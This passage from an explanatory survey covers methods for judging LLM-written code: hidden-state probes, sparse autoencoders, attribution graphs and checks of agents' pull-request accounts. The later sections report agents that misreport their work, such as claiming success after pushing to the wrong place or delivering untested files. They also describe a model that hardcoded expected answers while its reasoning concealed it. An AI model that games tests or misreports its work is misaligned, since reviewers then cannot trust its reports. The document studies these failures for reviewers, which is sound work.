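The researcher then chooses a hidden state. A model with 48 layers that writes a 500-token answer produces 24,000 hidden states, and most probes use only one. A common choice is the last layer at the last token of the code, because that state can include information from the whole prompt and program. Fast text-generation software often doesn't expose hidden states, so Klassert fed each finished answer back through the model that wrote it and recorded the states. These can differ slightly from the originals.

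Next, the researcher trains a classifier on the states and labels. One of the simplest is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights with one entry for each number in h, and p is the estimated probability that the program is correct. Training adjusts w and the constant b until correct programs tend to get high values of p and incorrect ones low values. More complex classifiers add little accuracy. In Klassert's main comparison, decision trees and small neural networks did about as well as this one.

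Finally, the researcher tests the probe on new problems. All ten answers to a problem have to go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the probe could match a test problem to its training examples and base its predictions on how often the model had solved it.

### Results on unseen tasks

In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested probes on five open code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. On unseen tasks from the same collections of short Python problems, the probes classified 73% to 79% of programs correctly. Classifiers given only the finished code were right about 64% to 75%, so the code itself contained much of the evidence.

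Accuracy dropped to between 56% and 69% when the probes were trained on one collection of tasks, MBPP, and tested on another, HumanEval. For two of the five models, assuming that every program was right would have been more accurate. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, for example, solved 79% of the HumanEval tasks, but the probe correctly classified only 65% of its programs. OpenAI's o4-mini, which read only the task and the code, correctly classified 93% to 97% of the programs, although it may have seen solutions to this old public benchmark in training.

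Bui and colleagues also report accuracies of 75% to 86% on functions from real repositories. But between 75% and 88% of the programs in that dataset were wrong, so a tool that rejected every program would have been about as accurate.

Klassert's probes on newer models ranked programs much better on LiveCodeBench than on BigCodeBench, the same gap as in their skill scores. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing) for probes on two different tokens:

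| Model | LiveCodeBench, first token of the answer | LiveCodeBench, last token of the code | BigCodeBench, first token of the answer | BigCodeBench, last token of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The AUC of 0.90 for Qwen3-Coder is strong for a single hidden state, but the first token of the answer, which comes before any code, already gave 0.86. Most of what the probe detected was therefore present before the model had made any mistake in the program.

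### Predicting success before the model writes any code

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (June 2026), Di Cicco tested whether a model's hidden state can predict, before the model writes anything, whether its code will be correct. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made one attempt at each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks and solved 40% of them. Di Cicco trained a logistic regression to predict these outcomes from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The average AUC was 0.881 over 50 random splits of the tasks into training and test sets.

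Longer prompts often describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone predicted success with an AUC of 0.657. To remove the influence of length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line relating each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state to prompt length, then subtracted the predicted values. A probe trained on the remainders still had an AUC of 0.842.

This shows that the hidden state contains more than the length of the prompt, but not that the model has information about mistakes it is about to make, because the tasks ranged from easy to hard and Di Cicco did not adjust for difficulty. To illustrate the possible effect of difficulty, suppose a hypothetical model solves 80% of easy tasks, 35% of medium ones and 5% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. It would solve 40% overall, as Qwen3-4B did, and a predictor that used only the difficulty labels would have an AUC of 0.85.

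A better test would compare tasks of equal difficulty, or check whether the probe predicts one model's successes better than those of another model with a similar overall score. Even if the signal proved specific to the model, it could not locate a fault, because the probe is applied before any code is written. It would therefore give the same score to every program written from the same prompt, correct or not.

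A team could still use such a score before the model writes any code, for example to send a task to a stronger model or ask the programmer for a clearer request. Once a reviewer has a diff to read, the score can only suggest how carefully to review the change as a whole.

### A direction for correctness

Comparing right and wrong programs for the same task removes the effect of task difficulty. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, did this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a prompt containing a task and the benchmark's reference solution, and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They did the same with a language model's failed attempt at that task.

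Subtracting one state from the other gives a difference vector for each task. Ribeiro and Devanbu used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these vectors varied most. A simpler method subtracts the average state of the wrong programs from that of the right ones. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for right programs and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first number affects a program's score. A new program with state (2.5, 4) would score 2.5 and rank above one with state (1.5, 0), which would score 1.5.

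In the main test, each model picked the reference solution from four programs, three of which were failed attempts by other models. On BigCodeBench, using the direction identified the right program in 50% to 56% of tasks, compared with 24% to 41% for asking the model about each program's correctness. Choosing the program with the highest average token probability succeeded in 5% to 6% of tasks, below the 25% expected from chance.

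That very low figure suggests that the reference solutions differed from the others in style. The models consistently assigned them a lower probability than at least one of the failed attempts, perhaps because people had written them and language models had written the rest. A direction fitted to such pairs could end up detecting code that doesn't look like a language model's, which would improve its results on this test but be useless for reviewing a model's suggestions.

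Ribeiro and Devanbu also ranked several programs written by the same model, where this difference in style should matter less. On HumanEval, choosing the top-ranked program raised the success rate by an average of 21.3% relative to a single attempt, compared with 17.7% for a ranking model trained for the purpose. On BigCodeBench the gain was 51.1%, but picking a program at random gave 32.5%, which means much of the gain did not come from the ranking.

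### Programs that differ in one fault

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, removed nearly all the incidental differences between right and wrong programs. They made one small change to each reference solution, such as replacing a comparison operator, deleting a statement or returning None. They kept only the changed programs that failed the benchmark's tests, which left 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval. The fault in the digit-shifting function, ">=" in place of ">", is the kind of change this process produces.

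They then found a direction from these pairs and tested it in two ways: on new pairs of the same kind, and on the earlier task of picking the right program from four. The results are averages over models, prompts and token positions:

| Direction fitted to | Test | Chance | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with one seeded fault | New pairs with one seeded fault | 50% | 83.3% | 71.6% |
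| Pairs with one seeded fault | One right program among four | 25% | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Reference solutions and failed attempts | One right program among four | 25% | 56.7% | 52.8% |

A direction that separated seeded faults well therefore did worse than guessing at picking the right BigCodeBench program. The choice of layer was part of the problem. Choosing the layer using BigCodeBench's own programs raised accuracy to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%.

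If a model had one general representation of correctness, a direction found from clean examples should have worked at least as well as one found from messy ones. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that distinguishing a program from a damaged copy and judging independent attempts are different abilities. The two abilities seem to overlap more on HumanEval's short functions.

Style may account for some of the difference, since both programs in a seeded pair come from the same reference solution. But the researchers also had a language model rewrite the faulty programs without changing how they failed, which should have restored some of the contrast in style. Adding the rewritten programs left the BigCodeBench result almost unchanged, at 19.0%. The seeded faults may also be unlike a model's real mistakes.

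The study did not test whether a direction learned from ordinary failed attempts can detect a single wrong operator in an otherwise good program. This reverse test matters more for review. Current models make fewer gross errors than the models in these experiments, so small faults are likely to be a larger share of what reviewers have to find.

The same study tried 576 combinations of method, prompt, token position, training data, benchmark and model. Using the average difference generally worked better than principal component analysis, but few other choices worked consistently across settings. Averaging the hidden states over the whole program worked best on BigCodeBench, while using the last token worked best on HumanEval. Average accuracy on BigCodeBench was 22% when the directions were fitted to tasks generated by a language model. A team would therefore have to tune and test a probe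 on its own kind of code.

### Finding the faulty line

Klassert also trained probes to rank the lines of LiveCodeBench programs by how likely they were to be wrong. As in Gros and Devanbu's study, the labels came from minimal repairs by another model, here Nemotron 3 Nano. In a manual check of 100 examples, the labels matched the bug's real location in nearly 90%.

When the program was already known to be wrong, the best probe put a faulty line among its top three in 81% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without the success rate of random picks, which depends on how many lines were faulty. In the known-wrong programs by Qwen3-Coder, which averaged 25 lines, the repairs marked 42% of all lines as faulty. If every program had that share, three lines picked at random would include a faulty one about 80% of the time. For GPT-OSS-20B, the share was 17%, and random picks would succeed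 about 43% of the time. The real rates for random picks are probably lower, because some programs have many faulty lines and others only one.

It also matters that the program is known to be wrong. Klassert found the task much harder when correct and incorrect programs were mixed, as they are in a review. In the version of the data limited to small bugs, only 1.2% of the lines in Qwen3-Coder's programs were faulty, so even a probe with a low false-alarm rate would flag many more good lines than bad ones. Klassert proposes first scoring the whole program with a probe and ranking its lines only if the score is low. A failing test would be a more reliable reason to look for faulty lines.

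### Sparse autoencoders

A probe combines the thousands of numbers in a hidden state into one score, and none of those numbers has a clear meaning. Models seem to represent far more concepts than a hidden state has numbers, so each number contributes to many concepts, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo this by rewriting the hidden state as a combination of a few features from a much longer list.

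An autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce its own input. It has two parts:

a = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a W_dec + b_dec

The encoder converts the hidden state x into a list of feature strengths, a. JumpReLU sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to give x̂, an approximation of x. The W and b terms are numbers learned in training, which minimises this loss:

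loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero strengths in a)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose the hidden state is (1.2, 1.6) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder could rebuild the state from the first two directions, with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with a strength of 2. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second term is smaller for the one that uses a single feature.

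The autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers guess what a feature represents from the text that activates it or the output tokens it makes more likely. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and classed a label supported only by selected examples as weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the label predicts when the feature will activate on new text, including text chosen to be misleadingly similar.

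### Features that predict and change correctness

Tahimic and Cheng, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2025), looked for correctness features in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They used 1,000 short Python problems from MBPP and read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so these features, like Di Cicco's probe, were active before the model had written any code. They chose one feature that was more active before incorrect programs and another that was more active before correct ones.

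The paper describes the first feature as a reliable predictor of errors. It flagged 98.5% of the wrong programs (its recall), and 70.3% of the programs it flagged were wrong (its precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.821. But Gemma-2-2B solved only 29.9% of the problems, so flagging every program would have given a precision of about 70% and an F1 of about 0.82. The feature's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 98% of all programs. AUC is a fairer measure, and the feature's AUC of about 0.6 is weak.

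The researchers also tested whether a feature could change the code. They used activation steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state while the model is running. They steered with a separate feature that was active more often before correct programs. In one case, the model's function for counting the characters in a text returned zero for every character, and with steering the model wrote a working version.

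Steering fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At Gemma's success rate, 1,000 programs would include about 701 incorrect and 299 correct, so steering would fix about 28 and break about 44, leaving the model slightly worse overall. Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the error-predicting feature is active, but a feature that flags 98% of programs would leave very few correct programs unsteered.

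In another test, the researchers changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write the steering feature's direction into its hidden states. This broke 83.6% of the programs that had been correct, while doing the same for an unrelated feature broke 19.0%. The model often produced comments or nothing instead of code. The direction therefore affects the model's output, but the model may need it to write any code, rather than to get the code right.

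Neither feature would explain much to a reviewer. The error-predicting feature mainly made words such as "None" more likely, along with some unrelated foreign words. An alert based on it could show a number and perhaps the word "None", neither of which identifies a requirement the code missed.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how information passes from the prompt through a model's features to one output token. To build it, researchers replace part of each layer with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict that part's output instead of reproducing its input. The graph starts at the tokens in the prompt and the code so far, passes through the active features, and ends at possible next tokens.

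Each arrow has a weight equal to one point's direct contribution to another:

w_ij = a_i × g_ij

Here a_i is the strength of feature i, and g_ij is how much feature j's input would rise for each unit of that strength. If feature i has a strength of 2 and g_ij is 0.3, feature i adds 0.6 to the input of feature j. The calculation keeps the attention weights fixed at their values in that run, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. The graph also includes error points for the part of each layer's output that the transcoders fail to reproduce. Software then removes the weakest points and arrows.

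No graph exists for the digit-shifting function, but one for the token ">=" might show strong paths from the words "number of digits" and none from the ">" in the special rule. If the features along those paths had reliable labels, a reviewer could learn that the model had followed a common pattern for checking limits. The method could in principle give reasons of this kind.

### CodeCircuit

In *CodeCircuit* (February 2026), He, Zhao and colleagues used attribution graphs to predict errors in code. They had Gemma-2-2B solve MBPP tasks in Python and translated versions in Java and C++, and built a graph for each line of its code. They reduced each graph to statistics such as the number of active features, how densely the arrows connect them, and how much of the total influence comes from error points. A classifier made of decision trees used these statistics to estimate the chance that the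 line was wrong.

| Language | AUC, trained on the same language | AUC, trained on another language | Best baseline AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.80 | 0.53–0.55 | 0.51 |
| Java | 0.68 | 0.59–0.62 | 0.58 |
| C++ | 0.72 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.59 |

The middle column gives little support for He and colleagues' description of the signals as robust across languages. A classifier trained on another language did hardly better than the baselines, and for C++ it did no better than the best of them. Even the Python result would be hard to use in a review, because catching 95% of the faulty lines would also mean flagging 78% of the good ones.

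The comparison also doesn't show whether the graphs are needed. The baselines used token probabilities or simple measures of the hidden states, and none was a classifier trained on labelled lines. An ordinary probe on the same hidden states might do as well with a small fraction of the computation. A classifier that used only the line's length and position might also do as well, if longer lines produce larger graphs. GPT-4o labelled the lines by reading the code, without tests, so CodeCircuit partly learned to predict GPT-4o's labels rather than actual errors.

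In one example, the researchers used CodeCircuit to correct an error as well as detect it. Gemma wrote a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the search range, but one line set the upper end of the range to `mid` instead of `mid - 1`. CodeCircuit flagged the line, and the researchers found a feature in the line's graph that they interpreted as "greedy matching". When they set the feature's strength to zero, the model wrote the correct line.

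This is better evidence of a cause than a probe can provide, because changing the feature changed the code. But this is a single case, and He and colleagues report no test of the label on other programs. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe an experiment in which an edit changed a model's answer through a previously inactive pathway. A successful repair therefore doesn't prove that the feature caused the original mistake.

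CodeCircuit outputs only a probability for each line. Researchers came up with the phrase "greedy matching" after studying the graph by hand, with access to the model's weights and to transcoders trained for that model. A reviewer could not learn from the phrase what the program does wrong. Running the function on a list containing only 5, with 3 as the number to find, would show the fault at once, because the loop never ends.

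## Checking the model's own account of its change

Coding agents routinely attach a written account of the change to their pull requests. This account is easier to check than a probe's score because it usually mentions things a reviewer can look up, such as a file, a test or an input the code should handle.

### Four kinds of account

A code model can write a description of what its change does and a reason for choosing it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. When the model works as a coding agent, the software around it also keeps an action log, recording the files the agent opens, the edits it makes and the commands it runs, with their output, as they happen.

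The table gives invented examples for the digit-shifting function:

| Account | Example | What a reviewer can check | What the diff, tests and log can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | "Reverses the digits if the shift is greater than their number" | Whether the code does this | Little, if the statement is specific |
| Reason | "I check the length first so that the slice can't run past the end" | Whether running past the end would cause a problem | Whether this concern led the model to write the check |
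| Reasoning before the answer | "12 has two digits, so a shift of 2 triggers the special rule" | Whether each step is right and the code follows from it | Whether the model relied on these steps, and what it left out |
| Action log | A test command followed by "1 passed" | Whether the test ran, when, and with what result | Why the agent chose that test |

### Descriptions that don't match the diff

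Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code changes in 23,247 closed pull requests by five coding agents. They gave each pull request a score between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3 × s_s + 0.4 × s_f + 0.3 × s_t

Here s_s measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code, s_f measures whether the kinds of file it mentions really changed, and s_t measures whether its wording fits the type of task. The researchers counted a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch, and found 406 such pull requests (1.7%).

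This score can detect only coarse mismatches. A description of the digit-shifting function that mentioned a new function and a new test would score well if both files had changed, even if it got the special rule wrong. Gong and colleagues also labelled 600 pull requests by hand. Of those the score flagged, 74% were misaligned, and it flagged 55% of all the misaligned ones. The 1.7% is therefore a rough estimate of obvious mismatches, and many more descriptions may contain a false statement.

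The researchers then sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions into eight types. The most common type, at 45.4%, was descriptions listing changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or generic text.

Maintainers accepted far fewer of the 406 mismatched pull requests than of the others, but the gap varied a lot between agents:

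| Agent | Pull requests | Mismatched | Accepted if mismatched | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 406 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

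Copilot accounts for most of the overall gap. Without it, the acceptance rates would be about 62% for mismatched pull requests and 82% for the rest. The association remained significant after Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

The description may not be why maintainers rejected the code. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). This suggests that some agents posted a plan and stopped before carrying it out, which would explain both the mismatch and the rejection.

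Mismatched pull requests that were merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. A few very slow cases inflated the difference. The paper's breakdown by agent, which omits 3 of the 115 merged mismatched pull requests, implies averages of about 34 hours for mismatched pull requests and 13 hours for the others. These figures measure elapsed time, and a pull request may spend most of that time waiting for someone to look at it.

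### Why similar text can still be false

Two other studies from January 2026 compared agents' descriptions with those written by people. Both used cosine similarity, which turns each text into a vector and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compares descriptions with diffs in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. The median similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people when measured with vectors from CodeBERT, a model trained on code and ordinary text, and 0.09 and 0.07 when measured by shared words. Ogenrwot and Businge conclude that agents' descriptions fit their changes about as well as people's do, or slightly better. But they did not score descriptions paired with the wrong diffs, so 0.94 might mean only that both texts are about software.

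Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, looked separately at commit messages, the short notes that accompany each saved step of a change. They used a small model to generate a message from each diff and compared it with the real one. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. For whole pull requests, they compared the description with the commit messages, without using the code, and people scored slightly higher, at 0.88 to 0.86. An agent that repeated the same false statement in both the description and the commit messages would raise its score. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their measures may not fully capture factual correctness.

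A true and a false statement about code can differ by only two words. "Reverses the digits when the shift is at least the number of digits" is true of the faulty digit-shifting function, but replacing "at least" with "greater than" makes it false. If the vectors are word counts, the two sentences have a cosine similarity of 19/21, or 0.90. Neither "at least" nor "greater than" appears in the code, so both sentences also share the same number of words with the diff.

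Vectors from a language model can capture more of the meaning, but one wrong phrase may hardly change the vector of a long description. Gong and colleagues tried such a model on their 600 labelled pull requests. It flagged 79% of the misaligned ones, but only 8% of all the pull requests it flagged were misaligned.

### What the action log adds

Checking each statement separately reveals many more problems. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 agent reports with the logs of the work. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and agents. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log supported.

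The researchers examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. In 69% of these claims, the agent had overstated what it had achieved, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong place and the requested pull request was unchanged. Another tested a plugin's startup with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

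If an agent reports that all tests pass, a reviewer can check the log to see whether it ran any. In a small study, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) ran 14 agent setups 18 times each and counted runs in which the agent claimed passing tests without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. Five Gemini CLI runs and two Claude Code runs had one of these problems, while most setups had none. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps with analysed logs. Entirely invented test runs therefore seem uncommon.

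A more likely problem is that the agent changed the code after testing it. In one example from *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A reviewer can check for this by finding the last edit in the log and looking for a passing test after it.

Even a test that passes on the final version may not cover the new requirement. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports 184 cases in which an agent's last test run passed and the agent claimed success without having done what the task required. In 93 of them, the last run used the repository's own test suite, which programmers may have written before anyone thought of the requirement.

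Long logs are tedious to read, so some researchers sort the entries automatically. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) describes a program that classifies actions such as searching, editing and testing, and applies it to 143,209 logs. The program can flag runs in which the agent edited code and never passed a test afterwards. On a sample of 500 actions, it agreed with the consensus of six language models on the main type of action in 82% of cases and on the kind of file involved in 77%. Since its labels may be wrong, a flag is a reason to check the log entry itself.

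The log contains the agent's actions but not its reasons for them, and sensible actions are weak evidence of a correct result. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* that agents had identified the right files in 72% to 81% of their failed bug repairs.

A language model can do some of the comparison between report and log. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both documents and instructions based on the kinds of false claim they had found. The model detected 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it detected 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers produced the labels used to score both methods, and note that the labels may share errors with their detector.

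### Whether stated reasons are faithful

To trust a reason, a reviewer would want to know whether it helps to predict what the model does in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this in February 2026 with 18 models. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer to a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated the normalised gain from the accuracy A of these predictions:

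gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain would be the share of errors removed, 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy.

A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about how that model decides, beyond good general arguments for the answer.

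For the ten models with published figures, between 6% and 15% of explanations were seriously misleading, meaning they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the four men.

None of the questions involved code. Each had two possible answers and a short list of facts that could vary, while a coding task has countless possible answers. The range of 11.0% to 36.5% therefore doesn't show how well a model's reason for one edit would predict its next edit.

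Other researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to wrong answers. The models' reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of trials. That figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint, so it doesn't measure how often models concealed a hint's influence.

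When Mehta told the models to report any hints, they always did, but the test also counted 68.2% of responses to questions without hints as reporting one. It searched for words such as "hint", so some of these responses may have said that there was no hint. Even so, reviewers may not be able to rely on the list a model gives when told to report its influences.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, looked only at cases where the hint had changed the answer. For three small models, the reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of these cases. But Zaman and Srivastava argue that this omission does not make the rest of the reasoning unfaithful, since a short text can't describe everything that happens inside a model. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in over 20% of the cases where the reasoning had left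 out the hint, so the written steps had affected those answers.

The researchers also generated the reasoning many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts about 90% of the time. For hints hidden in formatting, extra attempts made little difference. A reviewer normally sees only one attempt, and an influence missing from it is a problem whether the explanation is unfaithful or just brief.

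Both studies used general-knowledge or reasoning questions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) includes an experiment on code, in which a small model, Gemma3-4B, was rewarded during training for writing programs that passed visible tests. The model often wrote a table of the expected answers instead of solving the task, while its reasoning contained only generic remarks about debugging. Changes to the training made the model mention the table more often in its reasoning but did not necessarily stop the cheating.

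A reviewer could catch this trick without the reasoning, because the table is in the diff. It is harder to catch an influence that leaves no obvious trace, such as an old comment in another file that led the model to choose ">=". Customers of models such as Claude see only a summary of the reasoning, and the summary could also omit something the original mentioned.

### Asking a model to review the code and explain

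A team can also ask a model to judge whether code meets its requirements. It might seem sensible to request an explanation as well, but this can make the judgement worse. In March 2026, Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and faulty versions of short programs. They asked for a plain yes or no, for a verdict with an explanation, or for a verdict with an explanation and a repair. These are the shares of correct HumanEval functions that the models rejected:

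| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Asking for both an explanation and a repair made every model reject more correct programs, on this set and two others. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects. With the longest request, GPT-4o rejected 120 of 164 correct functions, up from 43, and accepted no faulty ones, down from 4.

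The models gave their verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation could not have led them to reject the code. The request itself must have affected the verdict. Its wording may be partly responsible, because the longest version asked for an explanation and a repair only if the answer was no. The results might differ with a prompt that required reasons for either verdict, or with newer models that reason before they answer. One such model, OpenAI's o4-mini, misjudged few HumanEval programs in the test by Bui and colleagues.

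The explanations were also unreliable when the models correctly rejected faulty code. GPT-4o described the right symptom for 98% of these HumanEval functions but the right type of fault for only 59%. The symptom is easy to identify because it is often just incorrect output. Across all models and programs, the explanations were right about the fault in 47% of cases involving a wrong operator, as in the digit-shifting function.

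A proposed repair is more useful than the explanation because someone can run it. Jin and Chen ran the original and repaired programs on the same tests, and overturned the model's rejection of the original if it passed and the repair did no better. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, this lowered false rejections from 70.7% to 23.2% and raised the share of faulty functions accepted from 0% to 1.8%. The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary review, because the tests included the benchmark's own, which define the right answers.

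Without such tests, a reviewer can look for an input on which the two versions differ and consult the requirement. If a repair changed ">=" to ">" in the digit-shifting function, the two versions would differ when shifting 12 by 2.

### Checking a description claim by claim

Suppose that an agent submits the faulty digit-shifting function with this invented description:

> This change adds `circular_shift`, which moves digits to the right and wraps them around. It reverses the digits only if the shift is greater than the number of digits. It checks the length first so that the slice can't run past the end. It also includes a test for the worked example, and all tests pass.

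Suppose also that the pull request contains one test, 100 shifted by 2, and that the log shows it passing after the last edit. The reviewer can take the claims one at a time:

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adds `circular_shift` | The diff contains the function | True |
| Moves digits to the right and wraps them round | 100 shifted by 2 gives "001" | True for this input |
| Reverses only if the shift is greater than the number of digits | The diff has ">=", and 12 shifted by 2 gives "21" | False |
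| Checks the length so that the slice can't run past the end | Python slices don't fail when they run past the end | Poor reason; the model's actual reason is unknown |
| Includes a test for the worked example | The only test is 100 shifted by 2 | False |
| All tests pass | The log shows one test passing on the final version | True, but the test doesn't reach the special rule |

The claim about the special rule deserves the most attention because it repeats a requirement from the task, which an agent can copy without implementing it correctly. The reviewer can test the claim with shifts just below, at and just above the limit. For the number 12, shifts of 1, 2 and 3 should give "21", "12" and "21". The faulty function returns "21" every time, so testing only shifts of 1 and 3 would miss the error.

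This method can't find a requirement that the description leaves out. If the agent had not mentioned the special rule, every remaining claim about the function's behaviour would be true. The reviewer therefore also has to look for the code and the test that correspond to each requirement in the original request.

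## Whether highlighting doubtful code helps programmers fix it

A highlight shows reviewers where to look but makes no claim they can look up, so it is useful if it helps them find faults they would have missed, or find them sooner. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, ran what appears to be the first experiment to measure this for generated code. They used code that OpenAI's Codex generated in June 2022. Current models write far better code, but how people respond to highlights may have changed less.

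Thirty programmers at a large American technology company each tried to repair three faulty Python functions. They had ten minutes per function and could run a set of tests at any time. Each programmer worked on one function with no highlights, one with highlights on tokens the model was unlikely to generate, and one with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. Only the highlights differed between conditions, and the researchers randomly assigned the functions to conditions.

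The tasks were easy exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice site:

- **Ugly Number** asks whether a number's only prime factors are 2, 3 and 5. Codex had the right idea but used the wrong function name and words such as "end", which is not a Python keyword.
- **Base 7** asks for a number written in base 7. Codex's answers had an extra "0".
- **Most Common Word** asks for the most frequent word in a text, apart from some banned ones. The code used an undefined name and had one small error of logic.

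### Two kinds of highlight

In the generation-probability condition, the tool highlighted every token with a probability below 0.694. The highlights tended to fall where Codex could have continued in several ways, such as the start of a loop, a comparison operator or a new variable name, and many of the highlighted tokens were correct.

For the other condition, the researchers built what they call an edit model, although it involved no machine learning. Nine other programmers had already corrected the same Codex outputs, six per task. The predicted chance that a token would be edited was the share of those six who had changed, deleted or commented out that token. If five of them had deleted an "end", its predicted chance was 5/6, or 0.83. The tool highlighted tokens that at least four of the six had edited. The researchers chose the probability threshold so that both conditions highlighted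 about the same amount of text, 205 characters for generation probability and 203 for the edit model.

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe their edit model as a best case. A deployed tool has to mark new code before anyone has corrected it. They suggest training a general edit model on the changes that users of coding assistants make, but did not build one. The automatic line scores that Gros and Devanbu tested often did little better than a constant guess on unfamiliar code, so a real tool's highlights would probably be much less accurate than the edit model's.

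### Speed, tests passed and usefulness

| | No highlights | Low generation probability | High predicted chance of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes, capped at 10 | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
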